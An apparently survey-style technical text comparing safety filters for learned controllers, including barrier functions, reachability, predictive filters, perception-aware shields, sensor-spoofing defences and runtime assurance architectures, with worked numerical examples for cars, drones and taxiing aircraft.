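An aircraft can have several control surfaces that share the work of a correction. Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give an exact test of whether the surfaces together can satisfy the barrier condition. If the condition is a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ ≥ b, the largest possible left side is

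M = Σ max(aᵢu_min,i, aᵢu_max,i)

A safe command exists at that moment if and only if b ≤ M. In the paper's example, four surfaces can each deflect by 0.5 radians, together producing a pitch acceleration of at most 0.5 × (0.75 + 0.65 + 0.55 + 0.70) = 1.325 rad/s². Each surface can move only 0.02 radians per 0.01-second time step, so it takes 25 steps to reach full deflection from neutral. The test can also include this rate limit.

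If a safe command exists, the algorithm increases the correction until the condition holds. When one control surface reaches its limit, the others supply the remaining correction. With n actuators, the correction changes direction at most 2n times, so an engineer can work out the filter's maximum computation in advance.

Autenrieb and colleagues compared the method with two general-purpose solvers on 2,560 random problems. With 32 actuators, the method took a median of 0.054 milliseconds, while the general-purpose solvers took 0.514 and 0.524. One of those solvers failed on 7 of the 1,920 problems that had a solution, all near the limits of what the actuators could do. If a gate treated such a failure as proof that no safe command existed, it could trigger an unnecessary emergency response.

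They also simulated an aircraft with a limit of 0.24 radians on its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The controller's target was 0.39. Without the filter, the aircraft reached 0.412. With it, the aircraft stayed within the limit at every recorded step, and the filter changed 1,088 of 2,200 commands. A safe command existed at every step, but the test does not guarantee this in advance because it covers only the present moment. A command that passes may still lead to a state where the next test fails.

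*Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control* (2026) compares safety methods on a simulated ground robot. A method with an ordinary barrier violated safety 8 times because its quadratic program had no solution. Three methods that looked further ahead had no violations, and one of them, FlowBarrier, needed the least computing time of all the methods.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

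Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest possible safe set, so nobody has to guess a barrier. It works backwards from failure, like the safety game for the delivery drone, but stores a number for each state instead of a mark. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, give the calculation for discrete time steps:

V_k(x) = min{ m(x), max over u of min over d of V_{k+1}(f(x, u, d)) }

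The present safety margin, such as the gap, is m(x), which is negative after a failure. The function f gives the next state, and d is a disturbance such as wind or another driver's braking. At the final step V equals m, and the program computes V backward from there until the values stop changing. The resulting V(x) is the smallest margin that will ever occur under the best control and the worst disturbance. The safe set contains every state where V(x) ≥ 0.

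The filter passes a command u if V is non-negative in every possible next state. Otherwise, it substitutes the command with the highest worst-case next value of V.

For a car that approaches a stationary queue and can brake at 6 m/s², V is the gap minus the stopping distance, or gap − v²/12. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the controller keeps proposing +1 m/s². If the car accelerates for a tenth of a second and then brakes fully, it needs 35.7 m to stop. The filter therefore passes the command at a gap of 40 m, but at 35 m it overrides the controller and brakes at 6 m/s². After a second of braking, the car has slowed to 14 m/s and has room for one more step of acceleration, so the filter lets a +1 command through and then brakes hard again. Engineers call this rapid switching chatter. It is uncomfortable, and real machinery may be unable to follow it.

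Some versions of the filter check only whether V is positive now. At a gap of 34.5 m, V is 1.2 m, so such a filter would allow +1 m/s². A tenth of a second later, V is −1.2 m and a collision is unavoidable. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) accounts for the time between control updates by moving the boundary outwards from the danger, so that the system cannot cross the original boundary before the filter runs again.

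The main limitation, as with shields, is state explosion, because the usual method stores V on a grid. With 100 points per variable, a grid over six variables holds a trillion values. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables.

A reachability calculation can also produce the control barrier function that designers struggle to find by hand. If V is smooth enough, it is a valid one, and the filter can use it to correct commands gradually. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) describes a related solution, the control barrier value function, which includes the permitted decay in the reachability calculation.

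### Predictive filters

A predictive filter does not need a map of the whole safe set. At each step it searches for a plan of N commands that begins as close as possible to the controller's proposal and ends somewhere known to be safe:

minimise ‖u₀ − u_des‖

subject to:

- x₀ is the current state, and xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ) for each later one;
- every state obeys the safety rule and every command is within the actuators' limits;
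- the last state, x_N, is in a terminal set where the system can stay safe forever.

The filter applies only u₀, then replans. At the next step, the rest of the old plan still works, and the filter can extend it with one more command that keeps the car in the terminal set. A safe plan therefore always exists if one existed at the start and the model is exact. The car never has to carry out the backup plan as long as it remains available.

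In the queue example, the terminal set could be "stopped before the queue". At a gap of 35 m, the predictive filter changes the commanded acceleration from +1 to −0.99 m/s², the highest value that still leaves room to stop. The switching filter would immediately brake at 6 m/s². The predictive filter brakes less at first but leaves no margin, so it must brake fully from the next step on.

The horizon has to be long enough for the car to stop. Stopping from 20 m/s at 6 m/s² takes 3.3 seconds, or 34 steps. A filter with a 20-step horizon finds no plan that ends at a standstill from that speed, even on an empty road, so it would limit the car to about 12 m/s. A larger terminal set, such as all states with gap ≥ v²/12, removes this limit. *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025) describes how to enlarge a small safe set using predictions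 and a backup controller.

A disturbance can push the system into a state from which no safe plan exists. Hsu and colleagues suggest falling back on the last successful plan. Another remedy is to soften the constraints by heavily penalizing violations instead of forbidding them. The program then always returns a command, but the system is not guaranteed to return to the safe set. Tube-based filters try to prevent the problem by planning with stricter limits, which leave room for every disturbance up to a stated size.

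### Projection onto reachable sets

If a safe set is already available, the filter can project the command onto it by picking the closest command that keeps every possible next state inside the set. These possible next states form a forward-reachable set, which grows with the uncertainty in the model.

Suppose the car's true acceleration can differ from the command by up to 0.5 m/s². Full braking is then guaranteed to produce only 5.5 m/s², so stopping from 20 m/s takes up to 36.4 m. At a gap of 38 m, the true acceleration must be at most −0.99 m/s² during the next tenth of a second. The filter must command at most −1.49 m/s², because the car might brake 0.5 m/s² more weakly than intended.

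Reachability-based trajectory design applies the idea to whole manoeuvres. Before the drive, a program calculates how far the car could stray from each path in a family of planned paths. During the drive, the filter rules out every path that might lead to a collision before the car can stop, and the controller chooses among the rest.

*Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) combines projection with a barrier. It takes a precomputed safe set for a linear system and adds a limit on how much of the remaining margin one step may use. A single parameter sets how early the filter intervenes.

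### How the filters compare

In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues tested the filters on the same simulated pendulum, which had to stay nearly upright. For six seconds, the proposed command was full torque in alternating directions.

The reachability program took about a minute on a laptop to fill a grid of 101 × 201 points. Its filter had a large safe set but produced some chatter. The barrier filter was smooth, but its safe set was noticeably smaller. A predictive filter with a 20-step horizon was both smooth and permissive, and it changed the commands less than any other practical filter. With a two-step horizon, it changed them the most. Predictive filtering needed several orders of magnitude more computation during operation than the other methods. A shorter horizon reduces the computation but also shrinks the safe set.

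An idealised filter given all future commands in advance did far better. It intervened for only the first 1.8 seconds. A real filter usually cannot do this, because it receives each command only when the controller outputs it.

| | Control barrier function | Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Predictive filter | Projection onto a safe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What designers must know | A model and a valid barrier | A model and limits on disturbances | A model and a small terminal set | A model and a precomputed safe set |
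| Work before operation | Finding and checking the barrier, with no general method | Solving for V on a grid | Computing the terminal set | Computing the safe set |
| Work at each step | A small quadratic program | Looking up V and comparing | Optimising a whole plan | A small optimisation |
| State variables | Many, if someone can find a barrier | About six at most | Many, if the computer is fast enough | Depends on the set, and easiest for linear systems |
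| Caution | Often excessive | Least, for the assumed disturbances | Falls as the horizon grows | Depends on the size of the set |
| Guarantee | Safe if a valid command exists at every state in the set | Safe from every state where safety is possible, up to grid error | Safe if a plan exists at the start and the model holds | Safe if the set is valid and covers all disturbances |

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) likewise finds that barrier and reachability filters need little computation once the safe set is known. The amount depends on what else the filter does. Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, measured 32 milliseconds per step for a reachability filter on a simulated taxiing aircraft with three state variables, which fits within their control interval of 100 milliseconds. This time included calculating error limits for the neural network that estimated the aircraft's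 position. Neither this time nor the 0.054 milliseconds for the barrier algorithm is a guaranteed maximum, which would require analysing the finished program on the hardware that runs it.

### Learned barriers and value functions

Neural networks can approximate a barrier or a value function when a grid would be too large. Some learn a barrier from expert demonstrations or from examples of safe and unsafe states, and others learn V by trial and error. Hsu and colleagues note that learning is slow when the only signal is whether a failure occurred. The margin m(x) helps because it also gives information about near misses. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) builds on work that uses reachability value functions as barriers, so that the filter corrects commands smoothly.

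Learning weakens the guarantee because the network can be wrong about where the safe set ends. Suppose a learned V can be up to 2 m too high. If the car accelerates from a gap of 34 m to the queue, the true value at the next step is −1.7 m, but the network may output +0.3 m, which lets the command pass. The car then hits the queue at about 4.5 m/s. Requiring a learned value of at least 2 m would prevent this, provided the error never exceeds 2 m. Wabersich and colleagues used such a margin to cover the numerical error of their grid.

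Testing cannot easily establish the network's largest error. If the network makes no mistakes in 3,000 randomly chosen states, an engineer can be 95% confident that it is wrong in fewer than about 0.1% of states. But a learned controller does not visit states at random. If higher speed brings more reward, the controller will operate close to the edge of the safe set, where small errors matter most.

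Hsu and colleagues conclude that filters based on neural value functions provide no guarantee by themselves. Statistical theory can provide a probabilistic guarantee if the conditions in use come from the same distribution as those in training, but this assumption fails when an attacker chooses the conditions.

A safer arrangement uses the network to propose a backup plan and a separate program to check it. The program calculates every state the plan could reach under the assumed disturbances. It accepts the controller's command only if none of those states is a failure and the plan always ends in a known safe set. If the model and the limits on the disturbances are right, a badly trained network causes unnecessary interventions instead of crashes.

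## Gating actions when the state estimate may be wrong

A gate that reads the same false data as the controller can approve a dangerous action. In the barrier example, a car travelling at 20 m/s is 40 m behind another travelling at 15 m/s. With h = gap − 1.8 × speed and a decay rate of 0.5 per second, the filter requires the following car to brake at 1.67 m/s² or more. If the sensors report a gap of 60 m, h appears to be 24 m instead of 4 m, and the filter permits any acceleration up to 3.89 m/s², so the controller's proposed +1 m/s² passes unchanged. Rober and colleagues confirm in simulation that false measurements can make an ordinary safety filter pass unsafe commands.

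Suppose instead that the gate allows for an error of up to 20 m. If the reading is 60 m, the true gap could be anywhere from 40 to 80 m, and the command has to be safe across that whole range. A shorter gap always requires more braking here, so the gate only needs to check 40 m, and it again requires braking at 1.67 m/s².

This allowance restricts the car even when the reading is correct. An acceleration of +1 m/s² is acceptable at a true gap of 49.6 m or more, but the gate blocks it until the measured gap reaches 69.6 m.

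### Actions that are safe in every possible state

The general remedy is to approve an action only if it is safe in every state that fits the data. If X is the set of those states and A(x) is the set of actions the gate would allow in a known state x, the allowed actions are

A(X) = the actions that belong to A(x) for every x in X

The set X has to contain the true state, or the guarantee fails. It also has to be small enough to leave at least one action. The main methods differ in how they account for the possible states:

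| Method | How it accounts for the possible states | What its guarantee assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal shield | From the estimator's past errors | New observations resemble the calibration data |
| Interval POMDP shield | From the history of actions and observations, with measured error rates | The true error rates lie within the measured intervals |
| GUARDIAN | By calculating how far a limited change in the input can shift the estimate | No change exceeds ε |
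| Robust barrier functions | By adding a margin to the safety condition | The estimation error has a limit |
| Secure safety filter | By testing which groups of sensors fit the same motion | At most a known number of sensors are false |

### Conformal shields

Conformal prediction replaces an estimator's single best guess with a set of guesses that contains the truth at a chosen rate. For a neural network that gives each possible state a probability, the standard procedure is:

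1. Collect n observations with known true states that played no part in training.
2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true state.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate α, and take as the threshold the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the scores run from smallest to largest.
4. During operation, include every state whose probability is at least 1 minus the threshold.

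The resulting set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α, even if the network is poor, though a poor network produces larger sets. The guarantee requires the calibration data and the new data to be exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same source and that their order carries no information.

Scarbro and colleagues built a shield on this idea for an aircraft that follows the centreline of a taxiway. They set aside 825 of their 5,500 camera images for calibration. For 95% coverage, the procedure above would use the 785th smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.93, so that the set includes every state with a probability of at least 7%. If the network gives 60% to "on the centreline", 30% to "slightly left", 8% to "far left" and 2% to "slightly right", the set contains the first three. The shield looks up these states in its ordinary table and allows only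 the actions listed for all three. Steering left may be fine on the centreline, but the shield blocks it because the aircraft might be far left.

Scarbro and colleagues ran their tests on a small simulated robot instead of the aircraft. The robot had 15 possible states, one for each combination of five distances from the centreline and three headings, and could go straight, left or right. Even 15 states can form 32,767 sets, so they suggest computing the shield's output only for sets that occur. They used a model checker to calculate what would happen over runs of up to 30 steps at 95%, 99% and 99.5% coverage.

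Higher coverage made failures less likely, but it also produced larger sets, so the shield more often had no action left to allow. This was uncommon at 95% coverage, and the robot completed more runs than with a shield that used only the network's best estimate. At the two higher levels, the robot often got stuck and completed fewer runs than with that shield.

Coverage is an average over all observations, which weakens the guarantee for a moving vehicle. Suppose that 10% of the calibration images come from near the taxiway's edge, and that the set of possible states contains the true state for 59% of those images and 99% of the others. The average is the required 95%, but if the vehicle later spends half its time near the edge, coverage drops to 79%. The chance of at least one miss also grows with the length of a run. If misses were independent, sets with 95% coverage would miss the true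 state at least once in 64% of 20-step runs.

Scarbro and colleagues recognise that their shield causes the first problem by changing which states the robot visits. They propose collecting new calibration data with the shield running and repeating the process, but leave this to future work, along with a proof that the shielded system is safe. The ordinary shield's bound of 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ does not apply here, because it requires the true state.

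An attacker can break the assumption by projecting a pattern into the camera, which produces images unlike any in the calibration data. The network may then assign the true state a probability near zero, and the guarantee no longer limits how often the set excludes the true state.

### Shielding with a history of observations

One blurred image may fit several states, but earlier images can make some of them unlikely. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, describes this situation. It adds to an MDP a set of observations and the probability Z(o | s) of receiving observation o in state s. The system keeps a belief b, which gives the probability of each state. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

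b′(s′) = Z(o | s′) Σₛ P(s, a, s′) b(s) / N

where N is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Engineers usually have to estimate Z from labelled data. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) replaces each estimate with a Clopper-Pearson interval, as robust shields do for transition probabilities. Many beliefs then fit the same history. The shield allows an action only if, under every such belief, the ordinary shield would allow it with probability at least β.

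Their worked example has two states, which one can picture as a clear lane and a blocked one. At first, the probability that the lane is clear lies between 40% and 60%. The camera then reports "clear", which it does 70–90% of the time for a clear lane and 20–40% of the time for a blocked one. The lowest new probability that the lane is clear is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.538

and the highest, by the same formula, is 0.871. With β = 0.6, the shield blocks any action that is safe only in a clear lane. A shield that used the midpoint of every range would calculate 0.727 and allow it.

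The exact set of beliefs becomes too complicated to track because the number of its corners grows exponentially with time. Scarbro and Mangal therefore keep only upper and lower bounds on each state's probability and update them by linear programming. The simplified set always contains the exact one, so using it can block a safe action but cannot allow an action that would fail the test on the exact set.

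They prove that the system remains safe for H steps with probability at least β^H, provided that:

- the true observation probabilities lie within the intervals;
- the system starts in the safe set and always takes an allowed action;
- the ordinary shield's actions never lead out of the safe set, as was the case in all four of their test models.

At β = 0.95, the guaranteed probability of avoiding failure over 20 steps is only 36%. In the taxiing simulation, 66% to 73% of runs at that setting avoided failure. A car that makes ten decisions a second would need a β of about 0.99998 to guarantee a 99% probability of avoiding failure over one minute.

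The table shows the taxiing results for each shield at the setting that gave it the fewest failures. In these runs, the simulator drew the error rates at random from within the intervals, and a reinforcement learning controller proposed the actions. Each row covers 200 runs of at most 20 steps.

| What the shield tracks | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits that contain every possible belief | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
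| 500 sampled beliefs | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47% |
| One belief from the estimated error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Only the current observation | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |

Differences of a few percentage points could be chance, but the interval shield cut failures compared with the shield that tracked a single belief. A failure rate of 25% would still be unacceptable at an airport. The perception data were too noisy for any shield to do well. An older shield by Carr and colleagues, which records which states are possible but not how likely they are, blocked almost every run from the start. It treats a state with a probability of 0.01% the same as one with a probability of 49%.

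Scarbro and Mangal also compared their shield with the conformal one, using the perception data from the earlier taxiing study. At its lowest-failure setting, the conformal shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. The interval shield failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. If the aircraft can stop safely whenever it gets stuck, the conformal shield is better, although it completes only 2% of runs.

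The interval shield's extra computation does not always improve results. In a pole-balancing task where each observation nearly identified the state, every shield tested completed 97–99% of runs. In a refuelling task with 344 states, the interval shield was too slow to use. In the tasks where it could run, it took between 100 and 100,000 times as long as the simpler shields.

Because the intervals apply to each state separately, they remain valid when the controller visits some states more often than before. They do not cover an attacker who changes the error rates. For example, a camera that normally misses a blocked lane 20–40% of the time might miss it every time under attack. The study's "adversarial" runs do not test this kind of attack, because the optimiser could pick harmful error rates only from within the intervals.

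### GUARDIAN: calculated limits on the estimate

GUARDIAN, the filter by Rober and colleagues, needs no assumption about how often errors occur. It protects systems in which a neural network estimates the state, and it assumes only that the attacker changes no number in the observation by more than ε. At each step, the filter does the following:

1. It takes every observation within ε of the one it received. The true observation must be among them.
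2. Verification software calculates the highest and lowest estimate that the network could produce from any of these observations.
3. The filter widens this range by the network's normal error, which engineers measure after training. The result is the set X of possible states.
4. It passes the proposed command if the next state would be in the safe set for every state in X and every allowed disturbance.

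The second step is easy for simple sums. If an estimator computed 3y₁ − 2y₂ and each input could be off by 0.1, the result could be off by at most 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. A neural network combines many such sums with nonlinear operations. The software encloses the network's output between two linear functions. The resulting limits hold for every observation in the range but may be wider than necessary.

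For the fourth step, GUARDIAN uses the value function V from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which is non-negative inside the safe set. It calculates

Φ(X, u) = min over x in X and all disturbances d of V(f(x, u, d))

and passes u if Φ is at least 0. Otherwise, it substitutes the command with the highest Φ.

Sometimes even that command has a negative Φ, so it would not save the system from every state in X. Rober and colleagues prove that the true state can still remain safe. For a car approaching a stationary queue, braking harder is better whatever the gap, so if any command can save the car, full braking can, even if X also includes gaps too short for any command to help. The proof requires the same direction of correction to be right for every possible state near the edge of the safe set. It does not apply if the aircraft might be close to either side of the runway, because avoiding one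 side requires a right turn and avoiding the other requires a left.

Their runway experiment used images from a flight simulator, reduced to 8 × 16 pixels. The aircraft taxied at 5 m/s and had to stay within 10 m of the centreline. An attack with ε = 0.021 took the unfiltered aircraft off the runway, but with GUARDIAN the aircraft stayed on it from the same starting point. The researchers then sampled 100,000 trajectories consistent with the attacked images, and all stayed on the runway. The calculation took 0.032 s per step.

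Between 233 and 236 m along the runway, the range of possible positions extended beyond the edge. The filter responded with a full right turn, which moved every possible position in the safe direction. The 100,000 trajectories come from one attacked run, so they support the proof but do not sample 100,000 different attacks. The controller followed a simple steering formula, but the guarantee would also cover a learned controller.

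A second experiment tested a vehicle that located itself by its distances from four landmarks. The same ε caused larger errors when most landmarks lay along one line, because their distances then gave less information about movement across that line. GUARDIAN calculated wider limits in the affected areas and kept the vehicle further from the boundary there. It prevented every violation in 20 runs with each landmark layout, while the standard filter did not. A fixed margin would have had to be as large everywhere as the worst area required.

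The guarantee holds only if changes to the image stay within ε. An ε of 0.021 covers faint changes, but a bright light or a projected pattern can change pixels by far more. The true state may then lie outside X, and the filter cannot detect this. The method is also limited to about six state variables because it uses a reachability grid, and the proof covers only systems with one command or those that divide into parts with one command each.

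### Barrier functions with a margin for error

Barrier functions can handle larger systems, and researchers have adapted them to uncertain estimates in two ways. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tighten the barrier condition to allow for errors in the measurements. If only the car's gap is uncertain, by up to δ, the condition becomes

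dh/dt ≥ −κ(ĥ − δ)

where ĥ is the barrier calculated from the reported gap. With ĥ = 24 m and δ = 20 m, the car must brake at 1.67 m/s², the same result as checking the shortest possible gap. If the relative speed could also be wrong by 1 m/s, it would have to brake at 2.22 m/s².

This measurement-robust condition requires δ in advance, and with a large δ there may be no command that satisfies it. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, propose a robust barrier condition that works without δ:

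dh/dt ≥ −κh + c₁y + c₂y²

The filter evaluates both sides at the estimated state. The number y measures how strongly the command affects h. For the car it is 1.8, because each extra 1 m/s² of acceleration lowers dh/dt by 1.8 m/s. The designer chooses the constants c₁, which determines how large an error the system can tolerate without leaving the safe set, and c₂, which limits how far it can stray if the error is larger.

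For the car, a 20 m error in the gap changes the highest permitted acceleration by 0.5 × 20/1.8 = 5.6 m/s², so full protection needs a c₁ of at least 5.6. If c₁ is half that and c₂ is 1, the theorem guarantees that the car breaks the distance rule by no more than 3.9 m. The filter never uses δ, but the designer needs it to work out what the guarantee covers. The calculation does not include the limits of the brakes.

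Nanayakkara and colleagues prove that if the commands have no limits, this kind of barrier exists whenever an ordinary one does. Real brakes and engines have limits, so a designer has to check that the stricter condition can still be met.

Larger constants do not always help. In one simulation, a robot had to stay within 1 m of the middle of a corridor while its planned path led outside. The ordinary barrier failed with estimation errors as small as 0.1. With both constants set to 2, the robot was safe but stayed near the middle and barely followed its path. Very large constants can even reduce the error the system tolerates, because they make the command change sharply with the estimate. A learned controller whose output jumps between similar observations weakens the guarantee in the same way.

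*Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025) adjusts the constants during operation. Its filter samples states around the current estimate and calculates how much the command would vary among them. It then picks the constants that minimise how far the system could stray from the safe set. On a tracked robot, this took about 13 of the 20 milliseconds available per step.

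The robot drove around two obstacles on a raised platform, estimating its position from a camera and motion sensors. Without a margin, it fell off the platform and tipped over after 24 seconds. A margin with fixed constants kept it safe, but the robot deviated from its planned path for 35.8 seconds, compared with 16.6 seconds with the adjustable margin. A third version reduced the margin when the robot was farther from the boundary, without considering the current uncertainty. It was safe in simulation but broke the safety limit on the real robot.

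The adjustable version has weaknesses against an attacker. It checks only a sample of the possible states, so it can miss the worst one. It also takes its error limit from the position estimator's 95% confidence range, which describes ordinary noise rather than errors an attacker causes.

Rober and colleagues compared these methods with GUARDIAN on a system with one state variable, whose sensor was much more sensitive near one boundary than the other. At ε = 0.1, the measurement-robust barrier and the robust barrier with fixed constants were safe but more cautious than GUARDIAN, while the version with adjustable constants broke the safety limit. At ε = 0.2, both robust barriers broke the limit and the measurement-robust filter could not find a command, but GUARDIAN remained safe. The test favoured a method that recalculates its error limits at every step. Rober and colleagues also note that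 the other filters were not designed to resist attacks.

### Secure filters for falsified sensors

A limit on the size of the error is little use against an attacker who can make a sensor report anything. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that at most s of a drone's p sensors give false readings, without assuming which ones.

The filter searches, for every group of p − s sensors, for a recent path that fits all of the group's readings, the commands and the motion model to within a limited amount of noise. If it finds one, it keeps the state at the end of that path as a possible current state. It then chooses the command closest to the controller's that satisfies the barrier condition for all of these possible states, with a margin for noise.

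If one of a car's three sensors reports a gap of 40 m and the other two report 60 m, a majority vote is reliable only if at most one sensor is wrong. If two may be wrong, the secure filter treats both gaps as possible and chooses a command that is safe for both, so safe control can still be possible when too many sensors are wrong to identify the true state.

The method is limited by the number of groups it must test. The drone had eight readings, two each for position and velocity in each of two directions. Allowing for one false reading gives 8 groups to test, while allowing for three gives 56. A light pattern that fools two cameras counts as two false sensors.

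In flight tests, the secure filter kept a drone safe during an attack that made it behave unsafely without the filter. The proof assumes that an acceptable command always exists, which Tan and colleagues describe as hard to verify. When the filter found no acceptable command, it commanded a velocity of zero. Their method approximates the drone with a linear model, while *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) deals with nonlinear systems.

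### An earlier defence without a model

All of these methods need a model of how the system moves. In *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers*, Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) built a shield that needs only a simulator and treats the controller as a black box. They searched for small disturbances that would make the controller fail and used the resulting runs to train a detector of dangerous states. They then trained a second controller to return the system to states that the detector classifies as safe. During operation, the second controller takes over whenever the detector flags a dangerous state.

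On a model of an F-16 with 16 state variables, the defence succeeded in 96.4% of cases. Across 20 controllers for robots, vehicles and aircraft, its success rate ranged from 82.6% to 100%. The disturbances changed the aircraft's true state, as turbulence would, and not just its sensor readings. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the defence protects against false data, which could also mislead the detector. Both parts of the shield are learned, so the shield has no guarantee for disturbances that the search did not find.

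### Choosing how much error to allow

The error allowance must be at least as large as the real error, but a larger allowance restricts the system more. The table uses the earlier example of the car, with a reported gap of 60 m and a true gap of 40 m. At the true gap, the barrier condition requires braking at 1.67 m/s², and the car can brake at up to 6 m/s².

| Error allowed for | Highest acceleration permitted | Result for a proposed +1 m/s² |
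|---|---|---|
| 0 m | +3.89 m/s² | Passes, dangerously |
| 5 m | +2.50 m/s² | Passes, dangerously |
| 10 m | +1.11 m/s² | Passes, dangerously |
| 20 m | −1.67 m/s² | Correct braking |
| 30 m | −4.44 m/s² | Harder braking than necessary |
| 40 m | −7.22 m/s² | No available command is acceptable |

The stereo-camera attack made obstacles appear up to 20 m farther away than they were. An allowance of 10 m is generous for ordinary radar noise but gives no useful protection against this attack, which suggests that designers should base the allowance on demonstrated attacks as well as normal sensor errors. A fixed allowance large enough to cover the attack would slow the car all the time, but the input checks can reduce this slowdown by narrowing the range whenever independent sensors agree.

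In the last row, the gate can at least brake as hard as possible, because that is the best response at every possible gap. In other situations, no single response is best for every possible state. For example, if a lorry may be so close behind that braking harder than 1 m/s² would cause a collision, while the gap ahead may be short enough to require 1.67 m/s², no acceleration is safe in both cases. Better data might rule one of them out, but while a drone can hover until the data arrives, a car in motorway traffic has no similarly safe way to wait.

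## Choosing the response to a rejected action

A gate that rejects an action must supply a replacement before the next time step. The right replacement depends on how much time is left, how reliable the state estimate is, and whether the learned controller itself may be faulty.

| Response | When it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest correction | The state estimate is reliable and a safe command lies close to the proposed one | The system stays near the edge of the safe set |
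| Next-best action | The controller ranks a few actions and nobody has tampered with it | A corrupted controller also ranks its second choice badly |
| Slow down | The danger is uncertain and there is distance to spare | Too weak if the danger is real and close |
| Fallback controller | The gate keeps rejecting the learned controller's actions | The same false data may mislead it |
| Ask a human | Many seconds remain and the human has information the system lacks | The human may not answer in time |
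| Stop | A safe stopping place exists, or every alternative is worse | Traffic behind, or a blocked road |

The first two responses preserve most of the controller's performance, which is useful after an isolated mistake. But if the controller has a backdoor or learned from poisoned rewards, the smallest correction stays as close to the harmful command as the rule permits. Repeated rejections are therefore a reason to switch to the fallback controller.

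### When braking or stopping is dangerous

Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the driver behind reacts after one second and brakes at up to 5 m/s². If the front car brakes at 5 m/s², the rear driver needs a gap of 20 m to avoid a collision. If the front car brakes at only 2 m/s², a gap of 2 m is enough. A false alarm that triggers full braking can therefore cause a crash that gentle braking would avoid.

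A vehicle can also be in danger after it stops, for example in a tunnel or on a railway crossing. A drone that cuts its motors may fall on someone. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, describe a German study of cargo drones in which the safety system ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area. Ending the flight is acceptable there because the drones fly over unpopulated land.

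An attacker who cannot get a dangerous command past the gate can still try to make the gate reject safe ones. One false obstacle may cause an emergency stop. The gate can limit the damage by matching its response to the time available. It can brake gently while a second sensor checks the obstacle, and brake fully only when waiting longer would be unsafe.

### The runtime assurance architecture

Runtime assurance is the general name for arrangements that let an untrusted controller operate under the supervision of trusted components. Simplex is the best-known example. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), better known by its number, F3269, sets out a version for aviation. At each time step, such a system works as follows:

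1. An input manager checks the sensor data and attaches information about their quality, such as accuracy and delay.
2. A monitor compares the system's behaviour, or the proposed command, with a switching boundary.
3. Decision logic selects the learned controller or a fallback controller.
4. A switch passes on the command from the selected source and blocks all others.
5. If a fallback controller is in charge, the decision logic checks whether the return condition holds.

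The switching boundary has to lie inside the limit that the system must never cross. The space between them is the recovery region, where the fallback controller can act before the system reaches the limit. Four outcomes are possible. The system may never reach the switching boundary. It may cross the boundary, recover and return control to the learned controller. It may cross the boundary and remain safely under fallback control. Or it may cross the limit as well, which means the safety system has failed.

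The fallback controller does not have to do everything the learned controller can, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this difference as fundamental to Simplex. A car's fallback, for example, might only keep the car in its lane and slow it down. A fallback should also work differently from the learned controller, because two copies of one program share its design faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) gives this as a reason to combine different algorithms or types of sensor.

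A fallback needs more than separate software to be independent of the main controller. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists other things a safety case must examine, including shared sensors, power, processors, memory and timing. For example, a single power failure could disable both controllers. Some designs therefore use several fallbacks in layers. A car might first try to reach the hard shoulder, but brake in its lane if it loses the camera it needs for steering.

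A fallback can also be safe at first but cause problems later. A delivery drone that hovers whenever it is uncertain may run out of battery before it can land. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by checking whether a high-level command leaves enough budget to complete the mission.

### The latest safe moment to switch

Suppose a car is closing on a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s and its fallback controller can brake at 5 m/s². The total delay is 0.3 s, made up of, say, 0.1 s until the next check, 0.05 s of computation and 0.15 s for brake pressure to build. The car needs a distance of

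d = vτ + v²/(2b) = 20 × 0.3 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 6 + 40 = 46 m

where v is the speed, τ the delay and b the braking deceleration. If the obstacle is D metres away, the latest safe switching time is

t = (D − 46)/20

At 100 m from the obstacle, this leaves 2.7 s before the switch must happen. If the switch comes 0.1 s too late, the car has 44 m left and hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s.

The formula assumes that the car holds its speed during the delay. If the learned controller might accelerate at 2 m/s² until the brakes respond, the car needs 48.5 m to stop. On a wet road that permits braking at only 4 m/s², it needs 56 m even without that acceleration. At 30 m/s on the original road, it needs 99 m.

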